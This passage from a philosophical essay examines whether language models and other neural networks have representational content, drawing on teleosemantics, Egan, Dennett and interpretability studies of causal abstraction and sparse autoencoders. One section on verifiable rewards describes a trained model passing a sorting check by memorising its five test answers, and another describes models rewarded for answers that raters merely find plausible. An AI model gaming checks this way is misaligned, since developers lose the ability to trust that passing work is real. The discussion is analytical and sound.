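A biologist might object that natural selection requires a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas SmartCredit is a single network that changes.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. He builds on an example of Neander's, in which a player tries to match a lottery draw of seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Picking seven new numbers every time takes about 22 billion tries on average. Keeping each correct number and picking again only for the rest takes at most about 210 on average, even if the player has to find the numbers in order. The player has only one ticket throughout and keeps changing it.

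Arthur gives three conditions for this kind of selection. A system's features must vary, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must resemble recent ones in how long it lasts, so that improvements can build up. In a neural network, the features are the weights. Weights that produce smaller errors change more slowly, so they last longer. A small learning rate keeps each set of weights close to the one before.

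Variation is the doubtful part of the comparison with natural selection. Mutations are random, but gradient descent changes weights in the direction that reduces error, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls the crucial difference. Arthur replies that counting biased searches as selection does little harm, since selective breeding is biased too. But a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, while gradient descent calculates each improvement before making it and never tries the alternatives. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation in a large network's random starting weights, which contain many patterns for training to strengthen or weaken. That is probably part of what happens, but it fits less well with cases such as the neuron mentioned earlier that began by detecting the letters "iy" and ended up detecting "do it yourself".

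Defining selection by how long things last would also count weights that do nothing. A weight with no effect on the output has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent leaves it alone, as it does a weight already at its best value. To tell them apart, a researcher could change both slightly and resume training. Gradient descent would push the useful weight back towards its old value, which it had because of its effect on the output, but leave the idle weight at its new one.

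Teleosemantics requires only that a state exist because of its effects. A state in a trained network can meet this condition, even though biologists may reasonably reserve the word "selection" for populations. The connection between a state's effects and its existence is more direct in training than in evolution, where a useful mutation can easily die out by chance.

### The octopus and the telegraph

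Even if training gives a language model's states functions, those functions might concern only text. Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated this worry with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

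Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem for older AI systems in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up one string of symbols and find others, but will never learn what any of them stand for. Language models work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version the Vector Grounding Problem. The problem is to explain how these vectors could refer to things in the world without relying on people to interpret them.

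"Grounding" has several meanings, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, is relevant here. Linking the word "coconut" to a stored picture does not ground the word in this sense, because something must also make the picture a picture of a coconut. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

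This solution has two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. Proponents think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who had seen coconuts wrote about them, so the training text carries information about coconuts. This link is indirect, but so is the link between Luke, the logic student, and Peano.

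Williams is more cautious, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But it can still be part of good evidence for general facts about coconuts, such as that they grow on palms, and a language model could use that kind of evidence.

On this account, giving a model a camera or a body does not solve the problem. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model does not gain new powers of reference just because engineers attach it to a robot. That depends on whether the model's states exist because of information that guided successful behaviour. They find newer robot systems more interesting because developers train some of them on images, movements and tasks together. The same reasoning suggests that if the castaway had rewarded the octopus whenever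 its advice about coconuts worked, the octopus's states might eventually have acquired functions to do with coconuts.

### When the capital moves to Kraków

Most language models go through at least two stages of training, and Williams argues that the stages give them different tasks. In pretraining, a model does well by predicting a common falsehood if the text contains it. Whether a sentence is true matters only insofar as truth makes it more likely to appear.

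In fine-tuning on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how much people would like an answer. The developers then use its scores to train the language model further. If they asked people to prefer honest and accurate answers, an answer can score badly because it is false. Williams therefore concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of producing probable text, but that this kind of fine-tuning can give it the task of producing true answers.

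In his example, a model answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital of Poland. Then the capital officially moves to Kraków, but most people still write "Warsaw" and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is still a success if the model's task is to produce the most probable next word, but it is now an error if the task is to name the capital. The weights, activations and output are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training history.

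Fine-tuning usually starts with states that pretraining has already built, and it may hardly change them. Coelho Mollo and Millière count a state as having the new function if it persists through fine-tuning because it helps the model give accurate answers. This is reasonable if the state's contribution to accuracy really explains why it persists. Like the idle weight, a state that fine-tuning merely leaves alone does not meet this condition. There is a stronger case for assigning the new function to a state that fine-tuning would restore after damage because restoring it makes answers true again.

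### Rewarding what seems true

Raters can only reward what they believe to be true. Suppose most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and mark down the answer "Canberra". Training will strengthen "Sydney", and nothing in the process will register a mistake. Perhaps, then, fine-tuning selects answers that raters would approve of, which gives a third possible task for the model in Williams's example:

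| Task | Before the move | After the move, before the news spreads | After the news spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a probable next word | Success | Success | Error |
| Give an answer raters would approve of | Success | Success | Error |
| Give a true answer | Success | Error | Error |

One possible reply is that truth can matter in training through its effect on approval, just as nutrition mattered in the frog's evolution only through its effect on survival and reproduction. If raters know the capital of Australia or look it up, they approve of "Canberra" because it is true, and its truth helps explain why the model gives that answer.

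The reply fails where raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. Raters with no time to check a long answer about a rare disease will approve a plausible mistake as readily as the truth, so only plausibility can explain their approval. Whether the argument from fine-tuning works therefore depends on the subject. The same training could give a model some states whose function is to track the truth about capital cities, and others whose function is to track what sounds right about medicine.

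### What prediction requires

The contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning may also be too sharp, because a good way to predict text is to keep track of what the text is about. Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves, had no task except prediction, but it developed internal states that corresponded to the board, and editing those states changed its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively than they do for fine-tuning, that training selected these states because they tracked the board.

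Williams allows for something similar in ordinary language. A model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography could first work out the real capital and then replace it with a likely mistake. The whole model's task would be to produce probable text, but one of its intermediate states would have the function of tracking capitals. After the capital's move to Kraków, that state could be wrong about Poland while the output "Warsaw" was still a success. The task of the whole model therefore does not settle what its parts represent.

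Another model might produce the same text by relying only on which names often appear together. Williams proposes an experiment to find out which method a model uses. The Othello result makes the first method more believable. However, a program generated the games, so no physical disc influenced the training, and the network's states track at most a board in a computer's memory or the abstract game.

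Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that selection might even take place while a model reads a single prompt. If the prompt contains several colour words with their numerical codes, the model may carry out something like its own optimisation, favouring activation patterns that fit the examples. This stretches the idea of selection a long way, because learning from feedback resembled selection in that the model's answers were corrected. The prompt contains some right answers, but nothing in it corrects the answers the model gives.

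### One history, several descriptions

Every fly a frog caught was also a small dark flying thing and a piece of food. Jerry Fodor objected that "fly" and "small dark flying thing" therefore fit the frog's history equally well, which Cappelen and Dever also discuss. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, many philosophers have replied to Fodor since 1990, but the consensus seems to be that no reply is convincing.

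Shea answers by asking which property caused the behaviour to persist. Frogs kept snapping at dark specks because the specks were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were dark. That seems right, but "fly" and "nutritious object" are different contents, and Williams mentions both without choosing between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this kind of worry as misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. The choice could matter a good deal for Lucie, though it may matter little for a frog.

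Suppose SmartCredit's assessors gave low scores to people with low incomes and ignored where they lived. During training, one unit came to be highly active for applicants from poor districts, which reduced the error because most people there had low incomes. Neander's approach suggests that the unit represents the district, since its function is to respond to the district. Millikan's suggests that it represents low income, since later layers lower the score when the unit is highly active, and that helps only if the applicant's income is low. If a well-paid surgeon from a poor district applies, the unit is correct on Neander's reading but mistaken on Millikan's. The full training history does not settle which reading to prefer.

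History does help with the other puzzle about SmartCredit, which is whether the unit that runs high for low incomes and blank income boxes represents only low incomes or both. If no blank forms appeared among the old cases, running high for them never reduced any error, so the unit misrepresents them as low incomes. If there were blank forms and the assessors marked them down too, training selected the unit for detecting both. The bank could check its records to find out.

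### Does the theory start too late?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system first comes to have any content. Wu argues that selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only if some other part of the system already uses it, so the theory starts from a system already organised to use its states as guides. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, and does not object to teleosemantics as an account of which content a state has.

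Neural networks are a good reply to this objection, because engineers can follow the whole process from the beginning. Before training, the later layers receive activations from the earlier ones only because the architecture connects them. They multiply and add random numbers, which nobody would call representation. Training then adjusts the weights until some states improve the output, and it preserves those states because they improve it. No stage of this process requires a later layer that already treats its input as being about something.

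Wu anticipates this kind of reply and answers that a physical description does not explain why any of these states count as representations. A supporter of teleosemantics can say that being a representation consists in having the right kind of history and use, just as being a grandmother consists in having a child who has a child. Wu may reject that definition, but doing so would not show that the theory is circular.

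Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. Wu is interested in states whose failures register within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. A frog that swallows a bead may never register the mistake, and a model that answers "Warsaw" may not either. Teleosemantics explains how a state can be wrong, but not how the system could notice the error.

On this theory, even fairly simple systems can have content. In a comment on the Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that people also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. A state in an oven's controller might well represent the temperature, then, and misrepresent it when the sensor is faulty. That seems acceptable, since Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with content must have a mind or understand anything.

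### Answers that a program can check

Since 2025, developers have commonly added training in which a program checks the answers. The model attempts a problem, and the program compares the model's answer with a known solution, runs its code or checks its proof line by line. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer passes the check, not on how probable the text was or whether anyone liked it.

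For example, a model might be trained to say whether a number is prime, with the short program described earlier checking its answers. Few people have ever written about 5017, and a rater might easily think it was prime, but the program will find that it is 29 × 173. Suppose training produces a state that has a high value for primes because this leads to correct answers. If the state also has a high value for 5017, it is wrong by the standard of arithmetic.

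This standard of success is about as clear as any teleosemantics could have, but it is a problem for Neander's formula. Being prime does not seem to cause anything, so a state can hardly have the function of being caused by it. Collier contrasts Neander's theory with versions on which a state has the function of varying with a property. These work better here, because a state can have high values for prime numbers and low values for others whether or not being prime causes anything.

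Checkers have gaps too. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker tries it on the same five lists every time. A program that stores the five right answers will pass as easily as one that sorts. If training rewards both equally, it has selected for passing the test, and sorting is only what the developers hoped for. The developers can reduce this problem by testing new lists, whereas the bank cannot easily ask its old assessors to score new applicants. A proof checker leaves a smaller gap, since a proof that passes does prove the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question.

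When checking facts about the world, the checker often depends on an answer key. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and nobody updated the key, the checker would keep rewarding "Warsaw".

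## The views that do without human-readable content

An engineer at the bank might wonder whether anyone needs to settle these disputes. If borrowers with low scores default often enough, the bank can use the scores without deciding whether SmartCredit represents risk, past defaults or the assessors' opinions.

Cappelen and Dever give this attitude to an invented AI developer called Alfred. He thinks that saying a network tells anyone anything is only loose talk, because a network is a tool like a hammer. If a pedestrian detector beeps and the driver swerves, Alfred is satisfied, whatever the beep means and whatever the driver believes. A philosopher replies that people use an app like SkinVision to learn something, rather than to do something as they would with a hammer, and they can't learn from it without knowing what its messages mean. Cappelen and Dever admit that this does not refute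 Alfred.

### Output as evidence

Alfred's position has a stronger version, the No-Content-Just-Evidence view. On this view, a driver can treat StopSignDetector's red light as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that the light means "stop sign", much as we treat the height of a column of mercury as evidence of the temperature.

Evidence of this kind requires only probabilities. Suppose that 10 percent of applicants default, and SmartCredit gives scores below 600 to 60 percent of those who default and 10 percent of those who repay. Out of 1,000 applicants, 150 score below 600, of whom 60 will default and 90 will repay. A score like Lucie's therefore raises the chance of default from 10 percent to 60/150, or 40 percent, and the bank can act on that figure without a theory of content.

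Cappelen and Dever reply that calling the network a reliable detector of stop signs already assumes which property it detects. Strictly speaking, the light responds to some complicated numerical property of photographs, which they call S. Training shows only that most of the photographs labelled "stop sign" had S and most of the others did not. Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently, in which case they must be detecting different properties. People have reason to trust a thermometer's next reading because they know that heat makes mercury expand. Nobody knows of a similar link between S and stop signs, and tiny changes to a photograph can add or remove S without changing whether it shows a stop sign.

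Ordinary testing can do more than this suggests. If the network classifies 990 of 1,000 new photographs correctly, and they were chosen at random from the roads where the car will drive, it will probably be right about roughly 99 percent of later ones from those roads, whatever S is. The worry is more serious if the car moves to a country with different signs. But even the successful test depended on someone deciding beforehand that the light should come on for stop signs, because the network made no mistakes if it is judged as a detector of S.

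Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a full theory of reliability would come very close to reconstructing a theory of content, but reliability may not require content. A farmer can count how often a red sky misleads him about the next day's weather, although the sky doesn't represent anything. His interest in the weather is enough to determine what counts as being misled, and the driver's interest in stop signs could likewise determine when the red light is misleading.

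The evidence view is less useful for intermediate states, because an activation is evidence of everything it correlates with. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

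This view doesn't help Lucie much either. She can ask the bank to correct her file, or to show that its figures hold for people like her. But she can't say that her score is false, because on this view it isn't a claim about her. If she would have repaid the loan, she was one of the 90. Cappelen and Dever think she is entitled to a reason that justifies the refusal, which requires both the verdict and the reasons for it to have content. They concede that their own theory accounts for the content of the verdict at most.

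### Contents that nobody can put into words

Perhaps StopSignDetector represents S. Cappelen and Dever say there may be no way to express this property in a human language, then joke that they have just found one by calling it "S". The name picks out the property without explaining what it is.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, build a research programme on this distinction. They suggest that language models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call "xeno-representations". Researchers can designate one if they have a way to find it again, such as its coordinates in a layer or a procedure that detects it, but to interpret it they would have to explain in human terms what it distinguishes.

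Their best argument is that probes may find few strange concepts because of how researchers search, not because the networks lack them. Someone who trains a probe has to think of a label first, so probes naturally find familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues expect models trained on human writing to share many human categories, but they see no reason why every useful intermediate state should match one.

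They also offer a mathematical argument. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list. If a layer could be in infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that the possible groups of those states could not be listed, so some groups would have no finite description. But real networks store numbers with limited precision, so a layer has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N possible groups, each of which can be described by listing its members. With three states, for example, there are eight groups.

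Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and also that most of these groups play no part in what the network does. But the mathematics also can't show that networks use indescribable distinctions, because the weights that draw any distinction in a trained network are a finite description of it. The important question is whether any description is short and familiar enough for people to understand.

All of their examples are hypothetical. In one, an internal feature is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using a more precise relation that people have no word for.

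Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a candidate alien representation. Researchers must be able to find it reliably in different contexts, changing it must have specific effects, and attempts to describe it must remain weak or unstable even though the pattern itself is stable. Only the last condition concerns whether the pattern is alien, and an ordinary pattern that researchers had failed to interpret would also meet it. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, for example, seemed to have unrelated functions until he took account of the word that came next. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a representation with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

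Comparing different ways of predicting when the pattern is active would give better evidence. Researchers could start with patterns they already understand, to learn how often their methods miss an ordinary concept. If longer descriptions and better tools then gradually improved their predictions about the unexplained pattern, it would probably have an ordinary meaning that nobody had described precisely. If the descriptions instead stopped improving, while a small computer model trained only on examples predicted the pattern almost perfectly in new contexts, the descriptions would have missed a real regularity.

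People could also try to learn the distinction from examples, as children learn "red". If they learned to sort new cases correctly, they would have the concept, even if they could not define it. If they kept failing, the case that the distinction is alien would be stronger, though nobody could prove that the right words would never be found.

The pattern might still be just a useful step in the arithmetic, with no content. To argue otherwise, researchers would need to find mistakes, perhaps by looking for cases where the pattern differs from the one in similar cases and where making it match corrects the network's answer. This version of Harding's test for misrepresentation would not require naming the content, and success would be some evidence that the pattern was about something.

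Suppose the bank finds a candidate in SmartCredit and calls it pattern 41. Resetting it to its average value would raise Lucie's score from 550 to 640. The bank can then tell her what lowered her score, and perhaps which changes to her circumstances would help. She can demand evidence that pattern 41 predicts defaults. But no document could show that pattern 41 was wrong about her, whereas she could have answered "low income" with a payslip.

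### Egan's gloss

Another response is to stop looking for the one true content of such a pattern. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Egan thinks that vehicles are real parts of a system, but that scientists choose which contents to assign to them partly for convenience.

Her simplest example is a machine that adds. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into vehicles, such as the numerals "2", "3" and "5", and another assigns numbers to those vehicles. The machine adds if the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5, and so on for other sums.

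For something more complicated, such as a visual system, Egan's "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function the system computes, the steps it uses, and which features of the environment normally accompany its internal states. She thinks this is enough to explain the system's successes and occasional failures. When scientists add that a state represents an edge or a fly, they provide a "gloss", which connects the mathematics with the ability they wanted to explain. Egan applies the same account to patterns in a network's hidden units.

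Egan's main argument is that theories of content have failed to settle cases like the frog's. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she explains that scientists may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its habitat, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey. Once they have chosen "fly", a frog that responds to a bead has misrepresented it, but without some such choice, the state has no accuracy conditions. The choice has limits, since nobody could justify saying that a system's states represent stock prices unless those states tracked the market.

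Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, their content need not depend on our interests. That is right about ignorance in general, but the frog is a harder case for Orlandi, because the rival theorists largely agree about what triggers the state and what it does, and it isn't clear what further discovery would decide between them.

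In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies question whether scientists can separate content from the theory. To find a vehicle in the brain, experimenters look for signals that correlate with what they think the signals represent, then revise their ideas about both the signals and what they represent. Similarly, researchers could find Othello-GPT's board with linear probes only after they replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". But researchers may need a label to find a pattern without needing it to explain what the pattern does. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might be purely causal, but they think it would ignore an essential part of the science.

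In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir also argues that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows. This challenge is deeper, because Egan's theory proper can't leave content out if content helps determine which function a system computes, as Shagrir argued with his three-voltage device.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Egan starts with a mechanism and adds content to the description, whereas Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts with the problem of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

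On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs, and its beliefs are the ones in the most predictive interpretation. He excludes cases where the interpretation adds no predictive power. For example, supposing that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it will not move, but everyone knew that already.

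Dennett considers the objection that, on his view, people might have beliefs only because nobody is clever enough to predict them by physics. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett argues that they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

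Dennett's main difference from Egan is that he thinks the Martians' account leaves something out, whereas she thinks scientists' explanation is still complete without the gloss. Egan also assigns contents to particular internal states, while Dennett interprets the system as a whole and warns against thinking of beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

How specific a system's beliefs are depends on its connections to the world. A simple thermostat may "believe" that the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the belief is hardly about heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can detect shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, until only one interpretation was practical. SmartCredit falls between the simple thermostat and the enhanced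 one. Its 100,000 inputs would be hard to reuse for anything except assessing people, but its only output is a number.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* defends the intentional stance on the ground that it unifies behaviour. One intentional explanation covers behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers, as with the squirrel at the bird feeder. By that standard, saying of SmartCredit that "it took their income to be low" would add little if one simple mechanism handled every low-income applicant.

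### What Lucie could contest

Suppose a state in SmartCredit lowered Lucie's score, and that this state tends to correlate with both low incomes and poor districts. Lucie correctly reported a high salary on her form, but she lives in a poor district.

On Egan's view, the bank might gloss the state as "low income" when advising customers and as "poor district" when checking whether it treats neighbourhoods fairly. If it tells Lucie "low income", she can send a payslip and say that SmartCredit was mistaken. But the bank could then switch to "poor district", and the mistake would disappear. The same could happen under Cappelen and Dever's rule if the bank changed its lending policy. Lucie would be better protected if the bank had to publish its gloss before she applied and keep to it afterwards. Whatever the gloss, she could also challenge the theory proper by asking for evidence that the state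 lowered her score.

Dennett gives the bank less freedom, because it would have to use the interpretation that best predicts SmartCredit's scores. His rules also count against saying that SmartCredit falsely believed Lucie's income was low. He holds that people should normally attribute true beliefs to a system about whatever it has had the chance to learn, and her salary was on the form. It would be more natural to say that SmartCredit had her income right and marked her down for her district, in which case her complaint would be about unfairness rather than error.

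Lucie could test this by asking the bank to rerun her application twice, first changing only her address and then only her salary. The results would not tell her what 13,483 meant, because Dennett interprets the behaviour of the whole system, not the individual numbers inside it. If two interpretations predicted every score equally well, Dennett would say there was no further fact about which was right, so she would have no grounds for insisting on either.

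## Does internal evidence single out one interpretation?

Dennett would not choose between two interpretations that predicted every score equally well. But an interpretation of SmartCredit's internal states has to fit its activations as well as its scores, and a network has so many interacting parts that perhaps only one interpretation could fit them all. Nobody can check every possible interpretation of a network that size. Researchers have come close to doing so for networks with a handful of units, and they often judge the fit by a standard called causal abstraction.

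### Matched interventions

By this standard, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching results. Researchers write down the algorithm's steps and pair each step with part of the network's activations. They run the algorithm and the network on two inputs, the base and the source. In the algorithm's base run, they replace one step's value with its value from the source run, then let the remaining steps continue. They do the same in the network with the paired activations. If the outputs agree for every step and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Otherwise, researchers report the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

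The small XOR network described earlier passes this test with the algorithm "at least one but not both", which fits its hidden units. Hidden unit 1 pairs with "at least one" and hidden unit 2 with "both". Suppose the base is 0 and 1, and the source is 1 and 1. Copying "both" from the source makes it true in the base run, so the algorithm's output changes from 1 to 0. Copying hidden unit 2's activation makes h1 − h2 equal to 0, so the network's output changes in the same way. For each step, the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 combinations of base and source.

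The rival algorithm, "only x or only y", also gives the right answer every time, but it fails the test. One example pairs "only x" with hidden unit 1 and uses 0, 1 as the base input and 0, 0 as the source. "Only x" is false in both runs, so copying its value from the source leaves the algorithm's output at 1. Copying hidden unit 1 lowers it from 1 to 0, and the network's output drops too. Under this pairing, the algorithm and the network agree in only 10 of the 16 cases. No other mapping to the hidden layer could pass, because the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 produce the same hidden activations, which therefore can't distinguish "only x" from "only y".

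### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The test can therefore reject explanations. To find out how many pass, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three units each, on XOR. The network was small enough that they could search through the candidate explanations by computer, and they did so in two directions.

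They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after the rest is removed, and found 85. For each unit in a circuit, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values could match the unit's activations. Circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings of this kind, for a total of 45,543. This total excludes readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, which turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

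In the other direction, they began with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where matching interventions on the network and the algorithm always gave the same result. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

In a second network of the same size, they found 59 circuits and 114,230 readings. This time they also tried 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four passed the intervention test. This stricter test still left more than one interpretation, but far fewer than the huge totals, which counted readings that only had to fit the network's ordinary activations.

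When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though the decline levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which use the same units for many tasks, allow fewer competing interpretations. But the final layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

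### Different contents or different places

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in the second network, so we can see how they differ. One unit in the first hidden layer has three levels of activation, so the threshold between 0 and 1 can go in either of two places.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Activation | Line at −0.003 | Line at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Above both lines | 1 | 1 |
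| One | Between the lines | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below both lines | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting content | | "Not both" | "Neither" |

This is Shagrir's three-voltage device, except that training produced this one. The circuit's other first-layer unit also has three levels. In 12 of the readings, the first unit stands for "not both" and the second for "neither", and in the other 12 the reverse holds.

Whether these rival readings differ in content or only in location depends on the question. Under all 24, the first layer computes "not both", and only the location differs. But a unit has one of two meanings depending on the reading, so the readings differ in content when someone points to a unit and asks what it means, as Lucie did with 13,483.

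Many of the other differences are slight. The 24 readings assign 0s and 1s to the four hidden units in only six ways across the four possible inputs. Readings that share an assignment differ only in cases that never arise in normal use, such as "neither" being true while "not both" is false. An intervention can create such cases, so it may distinguish readings that ordinary inputs cannot.

Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Such explanations can still agree about what the network represents. A network may store the same result twice, in which case the explanations conflict only if each is meant to identify the only copy that matters.

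### If the mapping can be anything

Those mappings were fairly simple, since each one assigned ranges of activations to 0 or 1. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered mappings of unlimited complexity. They proved that any network then implements any algorithm for the task it solves, as long as five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as strings of text can.
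- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. If every input produces its own pattern, a mapping can work like an enormous codebook that lists, for each pattern, the value every step of the algorithm would have had. After a researcher swaps in a value from another run, the codebook can translate the new set of values back into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The codebook then does all of the algorithm's computation. The result doesn't apply to the two-unit XOR network, which breaks the second assumption by giving the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden activations.

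Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such mappings in practice. In one task, a network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. Agreement with the expected algorithm fell considerably by the third layer with linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, but was nearly perfect at every layer with flexible non-linear mappings. With the non-linear mappings, agreement exceeded 80 percent even for untrained networks.

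They also used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and break off before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the answer. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models of every size tested. An untrained model's weights are random, so it would be absurd to say that it keeps track of who gave what to whom. Non-linear mappings could also match the algorithm, less accurately, to two small trained models that never learned the task. The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, so the problem also arises in cases beyond those the theorem covers.

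Allowing only linear mappings restored much of the test's value. In the largest model, agreement rose during training roughly in step with the model's success, and came close to perfect only at the end. The restriction also has some independent support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear mappings but admit they cannot formally justify the preference. They add that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that the mapping had also learned some of the answers.

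### Features the network does not use

Linear mappings can mislead in another way. Suppose one direction in SmartCredit's activations separates applicants who follow fans of French film from those who don't, and the later layers ignore it. A second direction lowers the score. A linear mapping can pick out a direction between the two. If the bank swaps two applicants' values along that direction, a difference in whom they follow can change the activations along the second direction, and so change the score. SmartCredit then appears to penalise applicants for following fans of French film, although it doesn't.

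In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a combination a parasite feature and prove that linear mappings can produce one under fairly mild conditions. They deliberately created one in a small language model, making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. They also found one in Llama 3.1 8B's handling of addition, where researchers had expected a genuine feature.

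A plausible algorithm for adding 27 and 64 includes a step that carries the 1. If a researcher replaces that step's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. A mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation could reliably produce such changes. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent. That accuracy depended so little on dimensions that could control the answer is strong evidence that the carry feature was spurious, though not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

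### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods start with a hypothesis about what the network computes. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without one. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction in the activations, which researchers treat as a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. In its standard form, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model, an autoencoder might turn 2,304 activations into 73,728 possible features, with around 160 active at a time.

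Researchers label these features much as Goodfire labelled neurons. One language model writes a description of each feature, and another uses the description to predict which passages will activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score measures how successful these predictions are.

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In many cases, especially with larger models, the trained and random versions got similar interpretability scores. One possible reason is that text is already sparse, meaning that any particular word or topic is usually absent, and random weights may preserve this structure. When the researchers destroyed the structure by giving each word new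 random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

In the later layers of trained models, a typical feature responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests something more abstract, while features from random models mostly responded to one token or a few. So training adds something that the usual score doesn't measure. Goodfire's 95 percent figure for its descriptions of neurons came from a similar test, so it is weaker evidence of learned content than it first appears.

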